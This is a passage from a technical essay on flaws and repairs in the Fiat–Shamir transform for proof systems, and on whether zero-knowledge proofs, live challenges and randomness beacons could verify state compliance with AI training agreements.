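where p⁴, the number of possible values for each challenge, is about 2¹²⁴. With a hundred layers of about a million values each, every s is 20, the numerator is 16,120, and the bound is about 2⁻¹¹⁰. Kim proves some of the steps toward this result only on paper, including the one that connects the machine-checked bound to the polynomial the verifier actually evaluates.

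The bound applies only to the interactive protocol, since the attack on GKR rules out a general theorem about the non-interactive version for circuits deep enough to compute the hash. A proof for that version would need further assumptions and an estimate of how much security is lost over many rounds. Kim also proves nothing about the Rust program that comes with the paper.

Kim reports that the developers of a system called Longfellow used the proof assistant Lean to analyze a model of its non-interactive verifier. They bound the chance of a forgery by (1 + N + M)/2¹¹⁶, where N and M are the numbers of queries to two hash functions. An attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ queries in total therefore succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁵⁶. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) includes the transcript in its formal model. The attacker can query a shared random oracle and write any transcript, which the verifier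 then reads from the beginning using its own counters.

Security proofs in the random oracle model can expose an incomplete hash, because a verifier that leaves an important value out of the hash isn't sound even with a random oracle. They don't cover circuits that compute a real hash function. They also apply to a model of the system, and the software may differ from that model, as it did in sVote.

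The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. The software company Galois argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can make verification much faster and cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. SiliconANGLE reports that another Anthropic project produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, where mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. Several dozen AI agents generated 6 billion output tokens in the process. Claude and OpenAI's GPT also wrote Kim's Isabelle proofs. This doesn't make the checked parts less reliable, because Isabelle checks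 every proof the same way, whoever wrote it.

If so, choosing the right theorem will become the harder part. Some of Anthropic's library proofs show that a program can't crash with a memory error, but a verifier without memory errors can still accept forgeries. It would be more useful to prove that every value in each of the verifier's equations enters the hash before the challenge that governs that equation. This proof would require no assumptions about the hash function, and it would rule out most of the bugs described earlier, provided the encoding is unambiguous.

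### Keeping the hash function out of the circuit

Preventing the attack on GKR requires a different kind of repair. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest allowing only circuits that are too weak to compute the hash, for instance by limiting their depth or possibly their algebraic degree. In the earlier example, C* needed just over 250 layers, so a system that accepts at most 200 would reject it. The designer could also make the hash function deeper by applying it several times in a row.

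An honest computation may also need more than 200 layers. The prover can then divide it into shallower pieces and commit to the values at each cut before receiving the first challenge. A circuit with 1,000 layers would need four cuts, after layers 200, 400, 600 and 800. A forger can't evade the limit by spreading C*'s calculation over several pieces, because at least one cut would fall inside the calculation and the forger would have to commit to an intermediate result that itself depends on the commitments.

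Every cut adds to the prover's work and reduces GKR's main advantage. Khovratovich and colleagues say the security of systems with these limits is an open question.

Khovratovich and colleagues say that Polyhedra introduced mitigations along these lines for Expander, without specifying which. Such changes can block the published attack, but nobody has proved that they would block a variation on it.

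Arnon and Yogev consider limits of this kind highly impractical. Designers want hash functions to be simple and fast, whereas proof systems exist to check large, complex computations. A hash that is too hard for the circuit to compute is also a lot of work for the verifier, who has to compute it for every proof. The problem would be worst for recursive proofs, because their circuits have to recompute the hash.

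They also question the security benefit. A forger has some control over what goes into the hash, and a function that is hard to compute in general may be easy on certain inputs. The designer would have to show that the function is hard on every set of inputs a forger could produce.

### A puzzle between two hashes

Arnon and Yogev propose to keep the hash function fast but make part of its input hard to find. They call their method XFS, for extended Fiat–Shamir. For a proof with three messages, it works as follows:

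1. The prover computes its first message, a.

2. It hashes the statement and the message to get a puzzle, z = H(statement, a).

3. It finds a solution, s, which takes about ℓ steps.

4. It computes the challenge from a second hash that includes the solution, c = H(statement, a, s).

5. It computes its response and publishes a, s and the response.

The verifier recomputes the puzzle, checks the solution, recomputes the challenge and then applies the usual tests. Checking a solution is much faster than finding one.

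Under XFS, C* can still compute the commitment, 71, with its digest, 58, as the witness, and hash the commitment to get the puzzle. But it also needs the puzzle's solution to get the challenge, and it can't find the solution if that takes more steps than the circuit has gates. The forger has more time and could solve the puzzle outside the circuit, then add the solution to the witness. That would change the commitment and therefore the puzzle, so the solution would no longer be valid.

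For this reason, ℓ has to be larger than the circuit. The puzzle must also be hard for someone who has prepared extensively before seeing it, since a forger can spend a long time choosing the witness.

A Bitcoin-style puzzle doesn't meet this requirement. The solver has to find a number whose hash starts with a certain number of zeros. With 25 zero bits, this takes about 33 million attempts on average, but any single guess still has a one in 33 million chance of being right. A forger could build one fixed guess into the circuit and vary the rest of the witness until that guess solved the puzzle.

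Arnon and Yogev describe two puzzles without this weakness. In one, the solver builds a tree of hashes over a long list of entries derived from z. A hash of the tree's root then selects a random sample of entries, which the solver must reveal along with the hashes that connect them to the root. A solver who had built only half the tree would succeed only if every sampled entry fell in that half.

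The other puzzle, which the cryptographer Moni Naor suggested, consists of many small ones. For example, the solver might have to find 512 numbers whose hashes each start with 16 zero bits. This also takes about 33 million attempts in total, but the chance of guessing all 512 numbers at once is negligible. The solution is about one kilobyte long.

The prover does most of the extra work. At a million hashes per second, a puzzle for a circuit with 33 million gates takes at least half a minute to solve. A circuit with a trillion gates needs more than a trillion hashes, which would take about 12 days at that speed, or 17 minutes on hardware that computes a billion per second. The prover can work on the small puzzles in parallel. The solution grows to only about two kilobytes, and the verifier still needs 512 hashes to check it.

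A proof with many rounds could require many more hashes. Arnon and Yogev analyze only three-message protocols and leave the rest for later work. If a longer protocol needed a new puzzle before every challenge, a proof about the trillion-gate circuit with 1,000 challenges would take more than 10¹⁵ hashes.

The security proof for XFS uses an idealized model in which circuits can contain special gates that query the random oracle. Attacks like the one on GKR work against the ordinary transform in this model, whereas the standard random oracle model does not capture them. XFS is provably secure in the idealized model if the underlying three-message protocol is sound for circuits with such gates and meets some further conditions.

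GKR doesn't fit the model because it has more than three messages and because its verifier works from a short description of the circuit, which a circuit that queries a random oracle doesn't have. Arnon and Yogev therefore present their theorem only as evidence that XFS would protect GKR. The model also leaves out attacks that exploit the structure of a particular hash function, as well as the contrived commitments of Bartusek and colleagues.

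### Hash functions with security proofs

The repairs described so far either have no security proof or rely on some form of random oracle. Researchers are also trying to prove that a real hash function is good enough, starting from standard assumptions such as the hardness of certain lattice problems.

Canetti and colleagues had shown that no hash function with a short enough description can avoid every rare relation between its inputs and outputs. But a particular protocol may need the function to avoid only one. In the earlier example of false decryption, the cheating authority committed to 2 and 4 and ended up with the false factor 3. If it had fixed that factor in advance, it could have answered only the challenge 5 for those commitments. Every pair of commitments has at most one such bad challenge. To prove that the factor is 3, the authority has to find commitments whose hash equals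 their own bad challenge. If the hash function makes this infeasible, it is called correlation intractable for that relation, and the transform is sound for that statement.

In *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, Chen, Lombardi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers choose a class of protocols, identify the property the hash function needs, and construct a function that has it under a reasonable assumption. Some of these functions use forms of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

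This is the strongest guarantee available for the protocols it covers, because it applies to an actual function whose code the forger can read. But it doesn't extend to most of the short proofs in use. As Khovratovich and colleagues note, this research has mainly dealt with computations with no private witness, or only a limited kind. One reason is that, as Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011, the usual proof techniques can't establish the security of short non-interactive arguments about general private data from any of a broad class of assumptions.

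Many different witnesses have the same short commitment, even though nobody can find two such witnesses in practice. A cheating prover with unlimited computing power could therefore choose the witness after seeing the challenge. A false statement may then have a valid answer to every challenge, so there is no single bad challenge for the hash function to avoid.

*Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, June 2026) extended the method to some proofs with several rounds. It uses commitments from which the holder of a secret key can recover the data, and it requires an efficient way to tell whether an unfinished transcript is "doomed", meaning that the verifier will reject it. The method works for a family of proofs in which the prover simulates a joint calculation by several parties. It doesn't produce the very short proofs that blockchains use, because a commitment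 that allows someone to recover all the data can't be much shorter than the data.

Arnon and Yogev say that methods proven secure under standard assumptions have limited practical use and often lack concrete efficiency. Deployed systems generally use fast hash functions such as SHA-256 or Poseidon and rely on the random oracle assumption.

The properties required of the hash function depend on the protocol. Chen and colleagues show that a version of Schnorr's signature for short messages remains secure even if the hash is just the sum of the commitment, the message and a random constant. Their proof uses an idealized model of the group, in which all the security comes from the difficulty of discrete logarithms. A general-purpose proof system has no such guarantee, because the forger may choose what the circuit computes.

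| Repair | Failure addressed | Strength of guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof buffer | missing prover messages | hashes everything the prover sends through it, but not the statement | very low |
| Explicit hashing of the statement, with prefix-free encoding | missing or ambiguous values | together with a buffer, allows a proof in the random oracle model | some extra hashing |
| Machine-checked proof | incomplete hashing and errors in the security argument | certain for the formal model, but the software may differ | formerly years of expert work, now falling |
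| Limited circuit depth | circuits that compute their own challenge | blocks the known attack; no general proof | excludes deep circuits or slows down the hash |
| Commitments to intermediate values | circuits that compute their own challenge | blocks the known attack; no general proof | more work for the prover |
| Hashing the generated equations (Fenzi) | programs that use the challenge to generate a statement | as secure as the underlying protocol | generating and hashing the equations |
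| XFS | circuits that compute their own challenge | proof in an idealized model, for three-message protocols | a puzzle with more steps than the circuit has gates |
| Correlation-intractable hashing | real hash functions that don't behave like a random oracle | proof from standard assumptions, for selected protocols | complex, slow functions; excludes most short proofs |

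## What the breaks mean for proofs of treaty compliance

How much these failures matter depends on who the prover is. Most of the broken systems protected elections or cryptocurrency, and the likely cheaters were election officials or thieves. A state using a proof to show that it was complying with an AI agreement would have more money and time than either. It might also have more control over the statement being proved.

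### What a state might have to prove

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many steps. In each step, the model processes some data and the training program calculates a small change to the weights. The rules could limit the total computation used in training, restrict the training data or methods, or forbid models that score above a threshold on certain tests. They could also combine conditions, for example by setting a maximum test score for models that learned to write code through more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning.

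Three such claims, written as statements for a proof system, might look like this:

| Claim | Public statement | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| The run stayed under a compute limit | training program, amount of computation, commitment to the final weights | data, weights at every step |
| The run used only approved data | training program, commitments to the data and the final weights | data, weights at every step |
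| The run produced a particular model | training program, commitments to the starting weights, the data and the final weights | data, weights at every step |

The commitments let a state keep its data and weights secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this arrangement for training data, where the data is a private input and a commitment to it is a public input. The training program poses a further problem because it reveals the model's architecture (how its layers are built and connected), which a state may also want to keep secret.

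Shavit treats the state under inspection as a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. The checks therefore have to withstand government hackers who may tamper with hardware, software and supply chains.

### The place of proofs in verification plans

Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs in 2023 as too inefficient for large training runs. He proposed instead that AI chips occasionally record the weights in their memory and that the state keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that repeating the recorded training produces the same weights. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Shavit suggests running this check on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

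*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices that either intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are not among the six, could help confirm that declared training runs took place as claimed, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared ones.

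Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computations today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. They assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even this. Zero-knowledge proofs seem well suited to this situation because they keep the witness hidden. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) presents new verification tools in general as a way to make AI governance credible without exposing secrets.

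As of December 2026, no AI agreement in force or formally proposed seems to call for a zero-knowledge proof of compliance. A draft that mentions one may exist, but the main verification plans do not depend on it. Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all write about agreements that states might make. The United Nations is at a similarly early stage. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarizes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which defines AI verification broadly as independent confirmation of how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly.

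### What proofs cost now

Proving a computation usually takes far longer than doing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reviewed the available systems and measured six of them. AI chips are fast because they use low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic over a finite field. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. One system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total to prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a model with 7 billion weights.

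Some systems avoid proving the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well a finished model performs. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how accurately the model predicts text or how it scores on a safety test. The trainer then compiles the circuit and commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test data only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the model to fit the data. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted, but it doesn't show how much computation or which data went into the model. It could support a rule about dangerous abilities but not a limit on training compute.

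The following times come from different hardware and are only roughly comparable. A token is a short piece of text.

| What the proof covers | System | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| one pass over 64 tokens | *zkComposer* | 124 million | 31 seconds |
| one score from a reward model, 512 tokens | *VRMaaS* | 8 billion | 3.4 minutes |
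| main operations of a test on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes |
| one fine-tuning step | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| one full training step | Kaizen | 10 million | 15 minutes |

The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At the same ratio, proving a three-month run on 10,000 chips would take those chips 250 years. This is a rough extrapolation, but even with a hundredfold improvement, the proof would still take two and a half years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also notes that training requires orders of magnitude more computation and memory than inference, the ordinary use of a finished model.

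Proofs of narrower claims are more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A laptop can check the combined proof for all 10,000 steps in about an eighth of a second. Proofs of inference are more advanced. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single chip. A state could therefore already prove how a declared model behaves on particular inputs, and perhaps how it fine-tuned a model, but not how it trained a frontier model from scratch.

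### What current systems hash

According to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models combine GKR or sumcheck with a separate commitment scheme. A treaty proof built from today's components would therefore probably resemble the systems that attackers have broken.

*zkComposer* divides a model into consecutive blocks of layers. The prover commits to the values that pass from each block to the next, then proves all the blocks in parallel. With 12 blocks, proving 64 tokens of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 31 seconds instead of 148. Running the model takes less than a tenth of a second.

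The paper states that every challenge must depend on all of the prover's earlier messages. Its explanation of the Fiat–Shamir transform mentions commitments and other messages, but not the query, the model's response or the circuit. The software may well hash these too, but a programmer who relied only on this explanation could make the Frozen Heart mistake, as readers of the Bulletproofs paper did.

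Each block also has its own transcript, and only the shared commitments connect one block to the next. Under the ordering rule, both blocks that use a shared commitment must include it in their hashes.

*zkComposer* takes account of the attack on GKR only by assuming that the underlying systems' circuits are too shallow to compute the hash function and the commitment. It doesn't check this assumption. If a circuit is too deep, the designer is supposed to split the model into shallower blocks.

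The fuller list in *VRMaaS*, described earlier, also includes identifiers for the verifier software and the numerical settings. It doesn't name the reward, which is the output that the proof is about. The reward may still enter the hash as one of the prover's messages, so its absence from the list is not evidence of a flaw, but a reviewer would need to check this in the code.

*VRMaaS* also packaged an ordinary inference proof for a blockchain and tested it. The proof remained valid with a different request, model commitment, numerical configuration, verifier or order of operations, and when it was reused later. The computation was genuine, but the proof did not cover what the provider claimed about it. A state could similarly present a valid proof about a small training run as evidence about a large one if the statement being proved didn't identify the run.

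### How a state differs from a company

The papers on Fiat–Shamir failures are not about treaties, so any judgment of how the failures would affect one is an inference from how the attacks work. A state and a company would be in different positions:

| Question | Company selling an AI service | State under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the circuit or program? | the company, normally for a public architecture | possibly the state, for a secret architecture |
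| Who chooses the public inputs? | the customer chooses the query | the state, unless other evidence fixes them |
| How much can the prover spend on retries? | less than it would gain by cheating | as much as a national security program can afford |
| Who can see the whole statement? | the customer | possibly only the state, with commitments in place of the secret parts |

In these respects a state resembles the trustees in a Helios election, who also controlled much of the statement. A thief eventually has to spend forged coins, which may attract attention, whereas a state benefits from a forged proof for as long as nobody notices. A state could find a flaw, tell no one and use it for years. A bounty of $500,000, like the one OtterSec claimed for the bug in Expander, would give it little reason to report the flaw.

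### A believable compute figure

If a forger has to accept a random value, the damage depends on where that value appears. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations and the proof system works with 254-bit numbers, as *VRMaaS* does. A random compute figure would be below the limit only about once in 2¹⁶⁷ attempts. Otherwise it would be far too large, and inspectors would reject it.

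This protection is weaker in newer systems, some of which use 31-bit numbers. The designers might express the compute figure in units of 10¹⁷ operations to make it fit, so the limit would be 1 billion. The largest 31-bit number is about 2.1 billion, so nearly half of all random figures would be below the limit. A forger could retry until the figure also looked realistic. These systems usually draw their challenges from a larger field, so the forger would probably have to solve for several public values at once, but each would still be a number of ordinary size.

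Usually, though, the forger can put the random value somewhere else. In the earlier PlonK example, the forger chose 7 and 1 as public inputs and had to accept 5 as the third. Suppose 7 is the amount of computation, 1 is the number of training runs and 5 is a hash of the training data. The only random value is then the hash, which everybody expects to look random, like the nullifier on Dusk. The state would have no data that matched the hash, but inspectors would discover this only if they asked to see the data.

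Outside evidence could stop this forgery. If inspectors had recorded the hash of the data before the state prepared its proof, the state could not solve for that hash afterward. Hashes of the weights could come from the chips, as in Shavit's proposal. If every public input were fixed before the proof was prepared, the weak transform would do little harm, as is the case with signatures.

The same reasoning applies to a state that wants to keep its exact amount of computation secret. It could commit to the amount and use a range proof, such as a Bulletproof, to show that the amount is below the limit. But if the state can choose the commitment freely, it can commit to a false, low number and give a valid proof for that number without forging anything. The proof is useful only if something connects the commitment to the real training run, such as readings from sealed meters. Once the meters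 have fixed the commitment, the Frozen Heart forgery no longer works either.

Fixing the public inputs would not stop a forger who can exploit unhashed values inside the proof. In Jolt, a forger could make the verifier accept false claims by adjusting other numbers in the proof file to compensate. With a flaw like this, a state could choose a believable compute figure and match every commitment that inspectors had recorded. The adjusted numbers would be in a part of the proof that no inspector would normally read. The Last Challenge Attack on gnark also let a forger choose all the public inputs.

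Unhashed values of this kind are probably the most serious known failure for a treaty, because they let the forger make exactly the false claim it wants without needing a suspicious circuit. They are also common, appearing in four of the six systems that OtterSec reported.

An ambiguous encoding could matter if a statement covers a list of sites. With a padding flaw like the one in leanMultisig, a state might add a zero to the end of the list and pass off a proof about three data centers as a proof about four, with the zero read as a fourth site that did no training.

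### A circuit that only its author can read

The attack on GKR works only on a circuit that the forger has prepared, so the threat it poses depends on who writes the circuit and who can read it. Existing systems for machine learning largely avoid the problem by making the architecture public. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, for example, the trainer compiles the circuit, but the auditor knows the architecture and the test and could recompile the circuit to check that it matches.

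A state with a secret architecture might give inspectors only a digest of the circuit, so nobody else could read the circuit it had written. Letting inspectors run the circuit on data of their choice would not help, because the altered circuits of Khovratovich and colleagues pass every such test.

An honest circuit for a treaty might also contain the hash function, as in other recursive systems. A state may have to recompute its data's commitment inside the circuit to show that it used that data. A long training run would also need to combine the proofs of its many steps. Xia and colleagues mention systems that fold these proofs into a single certificate, which normally requires a circuit that recomputes some of the challenges. A depth limit strict enough to exclude the hash function might then exclude the honest circuit too. A designer can avoid part of this problem by checking commitments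 outside the circuit, as Liang and colleagues do for the model's weights.

A state could also try to hide its architecture by supplying the training program as private data to a public circuit that can run any program. But Khovratovich and colleagues described attacks on this arrangement too, though only in outline. If the training program instead generates the equations for the proof, Fenzi's repair would require someone the inspectors trust to run the program, which is difficult if the state won't show it to anyone.

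A forgery that relies on a hidden calculation in the circuit seems less likely than one that relies on an unhashed value, because nobody has published such a forgery for a circuit written for an ordinary purpose. It would be harder to rule out, however, because reviewing the verifier's code can expose an unhashed value but not a calculation hidden in a secret circuit. The danger mostly disappears if inspectors can read the program and compile the circuit themselves, so whether the architecture is secret would affect security more than the choice of hash function.

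### Retrying with a national budget

A state could also retry far more often than a company. At 10²¹ hashes per second, roughly the speed of the entire Bitcoin network, it could compute about 2⁹⁵ hashes in a year. If each attempt takes at least one hash, its chance of finding a forgery in that year would be at most about one in 9 billion against a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸. Against an error of 2⁻⁸⁰, it would need about 20 minutes to find one.

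A treaty system would therefore need a wide security margin. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their protocol, which would be enough if the calculation is right and the software matches the protocol. Retrying is one of the easier problems to solve, since designers can choose larger parameters. But it can still help a forger who has another flaw to exploit, for example to get a random compute figure that looks plausible.

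### Could treaty software be safer?

Governments could avoid many of the conditions that led to the earlier failures, such as competition on speed. They could specify one proof system in the treaty, publish its code and allow years for review before anyone relied on it. Experts from rival states would have a strong reason to examine it. The parties could also require a machine-checked proof that the hashing is complete, which would rule out the most serious failure described above.

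The circuit could be public as well. Liang and colleagues treat four families of language models, including Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, as variants of one architecture that differ in a few components, such as the way they encode a word's position. The prover can swap these components without changing the rest of the circuit. The parties to a treaty could publish an approved circuit for each component. A state would then reveal which components it had used, and inspectors could assemble the circuit themselves.

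These are good reasons to expect fewer bugs, but they don't guarantee that there are none. Auditors had reviewed Solana's proof program before researchers found two flaws in it within eight weeks. A fixed list of components would become outdated as training methods changed, and every update would need another review. Developers might also refuse to reveal the components that give them an advantage. If both states used the same software to prove their own compliance, a state that found a flaw could keep it secret for its own use.

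A neutral data center like the one Harack and colleagues propose might let inspectors review a secret circuit without taking a copy away. But if both sides trusted such a facility, they could also use it to repeat parts of the training, as Shavit suggests. This would check the training directly, without the computation needed to prove it, so a zero-knowledge proof would add less.

A proof would also be only one source of evidence. Harack and colleagues consider all verification tools imperfect and recommend combining them so that they cover each other's weaknesses. A state that used a forged proof to pass off a large training run as a small one would still have to explain its power consumption, get past the devices attached to its chips and keep its staff quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that cheaters could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers have developed them much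 further, but circumventing several layers at once would be harder than exploiting one bug.

This argument works only if inspectors are willing to doubt the proof. If they found unexplained power consumption at a data center but had a proof that passed verification and said the training run there was small, they might decide that the power had gone to something else. Like an auditor who trusted sVote's decryption proofs, they might look for the cause in the wrong place.

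## Live challenges compared with stored proofs

Nearly every forgery described so far depends on the prover computing the challenge in private. The prover can then solve for a public input, adjust an unhashed value, build a circuit that computes the same challenge, or discard a failed attempt and start again. These methods stop working if inspectors draw each challenge at random after the state has sent everything the challenge tests. But someone has to be present to draw the challenges, and the record of the exchange is much weaker evidence for anyone who was not there.

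### A declaration, round by round

Suppose a state trained a model at two data centers, using 60 units of computation at one and 45 at the other, but wants to declare only 20 and 15. Chips at both sites have recorded hashes that tie the state to its real training record, so it can't invent another. The state's exchange with the verifier follows the interactive protocol that Khovratovich and colleagues describe, with arithmetic modulo 101.

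1. The inspectors compile the circuit, which adds up the computation at each site, and choose the parameters of the commitment scheme.

2. The state sends its declared figures, (20, 15), and a commitment to its training record. The inspectors compare these with the readings they already have.

3. The inspectors draw a random number, say 30. The extension of the declared figures is 20 − 5X, which is 72 at X = 30. The extension of the true figures is 60 − 15X, which is 14. The state now has to defend the false claim that the circuit's output has the value 72 at this point.

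4. The state sends a polynomial that reduces this claim to one about the layer before it. The inspectors check the polynomial, and only then draw the next random number. They repeat this through all the layers.

5. The last claim is about the training record at a random point. The state opens its commitment there, and the inspectors see that the values don't match.

The two extensions agree only at X = 4, so the lie would have passed in step 3 if the inspectors had drawn 4. Later rounds give the state similar small chances. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, with 1,000 challenges and at most three favorable values for each, the total chance that the lie passes is below 3,000/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹¹⁶.

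The state can't use the Frozen Heart method because the inspectors already have its figures when they draw 30. A circuit like C* could still compute a hash, but the inspectors' number does not depend on that hash.

Live challenges also limit the damage from unnoticed flaws. Nguyen and colleagues describe wallet software, including libraries from ZenGo, Axelar and ING Bank, that replaced many one-bit challenges with a single large one to save time. The developers expected this to be just as safe, but a cheater could choose the public numbers so that a false proof passed whenever the challenge was divisible by 2³², about once in 4.3 billion draws. A cheater facing a live verifier would almost certainly fail on the first attempt and face punishment, while one using a hash could keep trying in private until a proof passed.

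### What the exchange still depends on

A live verifier doesn't help if the prover can send a value after seeing the challenge that tests it. If a live version of Jolt let the prover send its opening claims after the random coefficients, the prover could solve for those claims as OtterSec did. The inspectors must therefore receive the whole statement, and every value that a challenge tests, before they draw that challenge.

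The commitments must also be binding. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that the live protocol's soundness depends on this and on the soundness of GKR itself. A state that could open its commitment to different values would wait for the last random point and then open it to whatever value matched. The inspectors therefore have good reason to choose the commitment parameters. With Pedersen commitments, for example, the state must not know how the two generators are related, but the inspectors may, since knowing this doesn't let them read a hidden value.

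Finally, the state must be unable to predict the challenges. If it has tampered with the inspectors' random-number generator, it can prepare a false proof as easily as if it were computing a weak hash. Tests of the generator's output might not reveal the tampering. *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, 2023), a survey of public sources of randomness, gives the example of a generator that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key, producing results that look random to everyone except the holder of the key. Inspectors could avoid such equipment by rolling a die 100 times, which gives about 258 random bits, and using a hash function to expand them into as many challenges as they need. The hash function is safe here because the state doesn't know the starting bits.

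The state needs protection too. The guarantee that a verifier learns nothing about the witness often covers only verifiers who choose their challenges at random, and inspectors might choose theirs to extract secrets. Interruptions can also expose secrets. In Schnorr's proof, answers to two different challenges for the same commitment reveal the secret, so the state must start again with a fresh commitment after a lost connection. Each restart gives the state another chance to cheat, but the inspectors can count the interruptions.

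### Choosing on the spot: the warhead protocol

Glaser, Barak and Goldston designed an arms-control inspection around random choices made on site. Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposes a way to confirm that a warhead matches a reference warhead without revealing its design. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains that a zero-knowledge proof is an interaction that includes coin tosses, whereas an ordinary proof is a fixed text.

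*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes a simple version with two objects. The host secretly exposes two films to the negative image of the reference warhead and seals them in envelopes. The inspector randomly assigns one envelope to each object. Radiation passing through each object then adds a positive image to the negative. If the two images match, the film comes out a uniform gray and reveals nothing about the design.

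A host with a fake warhead could prepare one film to match the fake, but this works only if the inspector happens to put that film behind it. The chance of that is one half in a single round, and the chance of passing every round halves with each repetition. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. If the host presents 25 warheads and one is fake, Philippe and colleagues calculate a 96% chance of catching it in a single round, because the inspector distributes 26 films and only one of them matches the fake.

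An error of one half or one in 26 would make a stored proof useless, since the host could privately try assignments until one worked. In a live inspection, each attempt happens in front of the inspector, and a failed one may leave an image that reveals part of the design. The guarantee holds only if the inspector follows the protocol, because an inspector who told the host the assignment in advance would get two gray films from a fake.

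### The cost of a live verifier

The same kind of collusion makes a live exchange about computing unconvincing to third states. If the inspectors had agreed beforehand to "draw" the number 4, the declaration of (20, 15) would have passed, and the transcript would look like any other. Two allies could stage the whole exchange. Signatures on the messages stop either side from denying what it sent, but they don't prove that the inspectors chose their numbers at random.

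Each party to a treaty might therefore want its own live exchange with every other party. With 50 parties making one declaration each, that would mean 2,450 sessions, compared with 50 stored proofs. Each session could take hundreds or thousands of rounds. At a fifth of a second per round, the messages would take only a few minutes, but the declaring state has to compute between rounds, so inspectors might have to stay available for days. A live exchange also can't go into a recursive proof in the usual way, because the circuit that checks earlier proofs has to recompute their challenges from a hash.

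Some states may see an advantage in this. If an unsigned transcript leaked, it would prove nothing to outsiders about the state's training runs.

### Challenges from a public beacon

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one. In the draft standard *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), each "pulse" contains 512 random bits, a time and a signature, and a chain of hashes links it to earlier pulses. Anyone can check years later which number the beacon published at noon on a given day.

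A state could publish a hash of its declaration and commitments in the morning, then derive its first challenge from that hash and the noon pulse. Kelsey and colleagues advise users to specify everything in advance, including the beacon, the pulse, and what happens if the pulse doesn't appear. Where users can't publish these choices ahead of time, the draft recommends default times such as noon, so that nobody can look through many pulses for a convenient one.

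A state can still retry if the rules are loose. It might register a thousand different commitments before noon and later show only the one that worked, so the treaty should allow only one registration per declaration. A beacon still greatly reduces the number of attempts. A beacon that publishes every minute produces about 526,000 (2¹⁹) pulses a year, while a state with the computing power assumed earlier could try about 2⁹⁵ hashes offline in the same time.

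But a proof with 1,000 challenges would take almost 17 hours if each challenge needed its own beacon pulse. Hashing one pulse to derive all the challenges would be faster, but the state could then retry offline in every round after the first.

The more serious weakness is the need to trust the operator. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists two purposes that fit a treaty well: to stop auditors from biasing selections, or being accused of it, and to stop the audited parties from knowing the selections in advance. But NIST is part of the US government, so other countries would have reason to worry that American officials knew the pulses beforehand. The draft standard lets an operator insert unpredictable outside values, which limits how far ahead the operator can calculate pulses.

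States could also combine several beacons. In each pulse, a beacon commits to a random value that it reveals in the next pulse, so no operator can choose its value after seeing the others. According to Kelsey and colleagues, the combined number is good even if only one beacon is honest. An operator could still refuse to publish after seeing what the others revealed, so the treaty would need a rule for that.

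### Tossing a coin between states

Two states can also generate a challenge without a beacon. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a divorced couple in different cities who want to decide by coin toss who gets the car. One commits to a secret number, the other guesses a property of it, and the first then reveals it. States could use the same idea to draw larger numbers. For example, the inspectors commit to 62, the state answers with 75, and the inspectors reveal 62. The challenge is the sum modulo 101, which is 36. The state can be sure that the inspectors didn't choose 36 to extract its secrets, and the inspectors can be sure that the state didn't choose it to pass.

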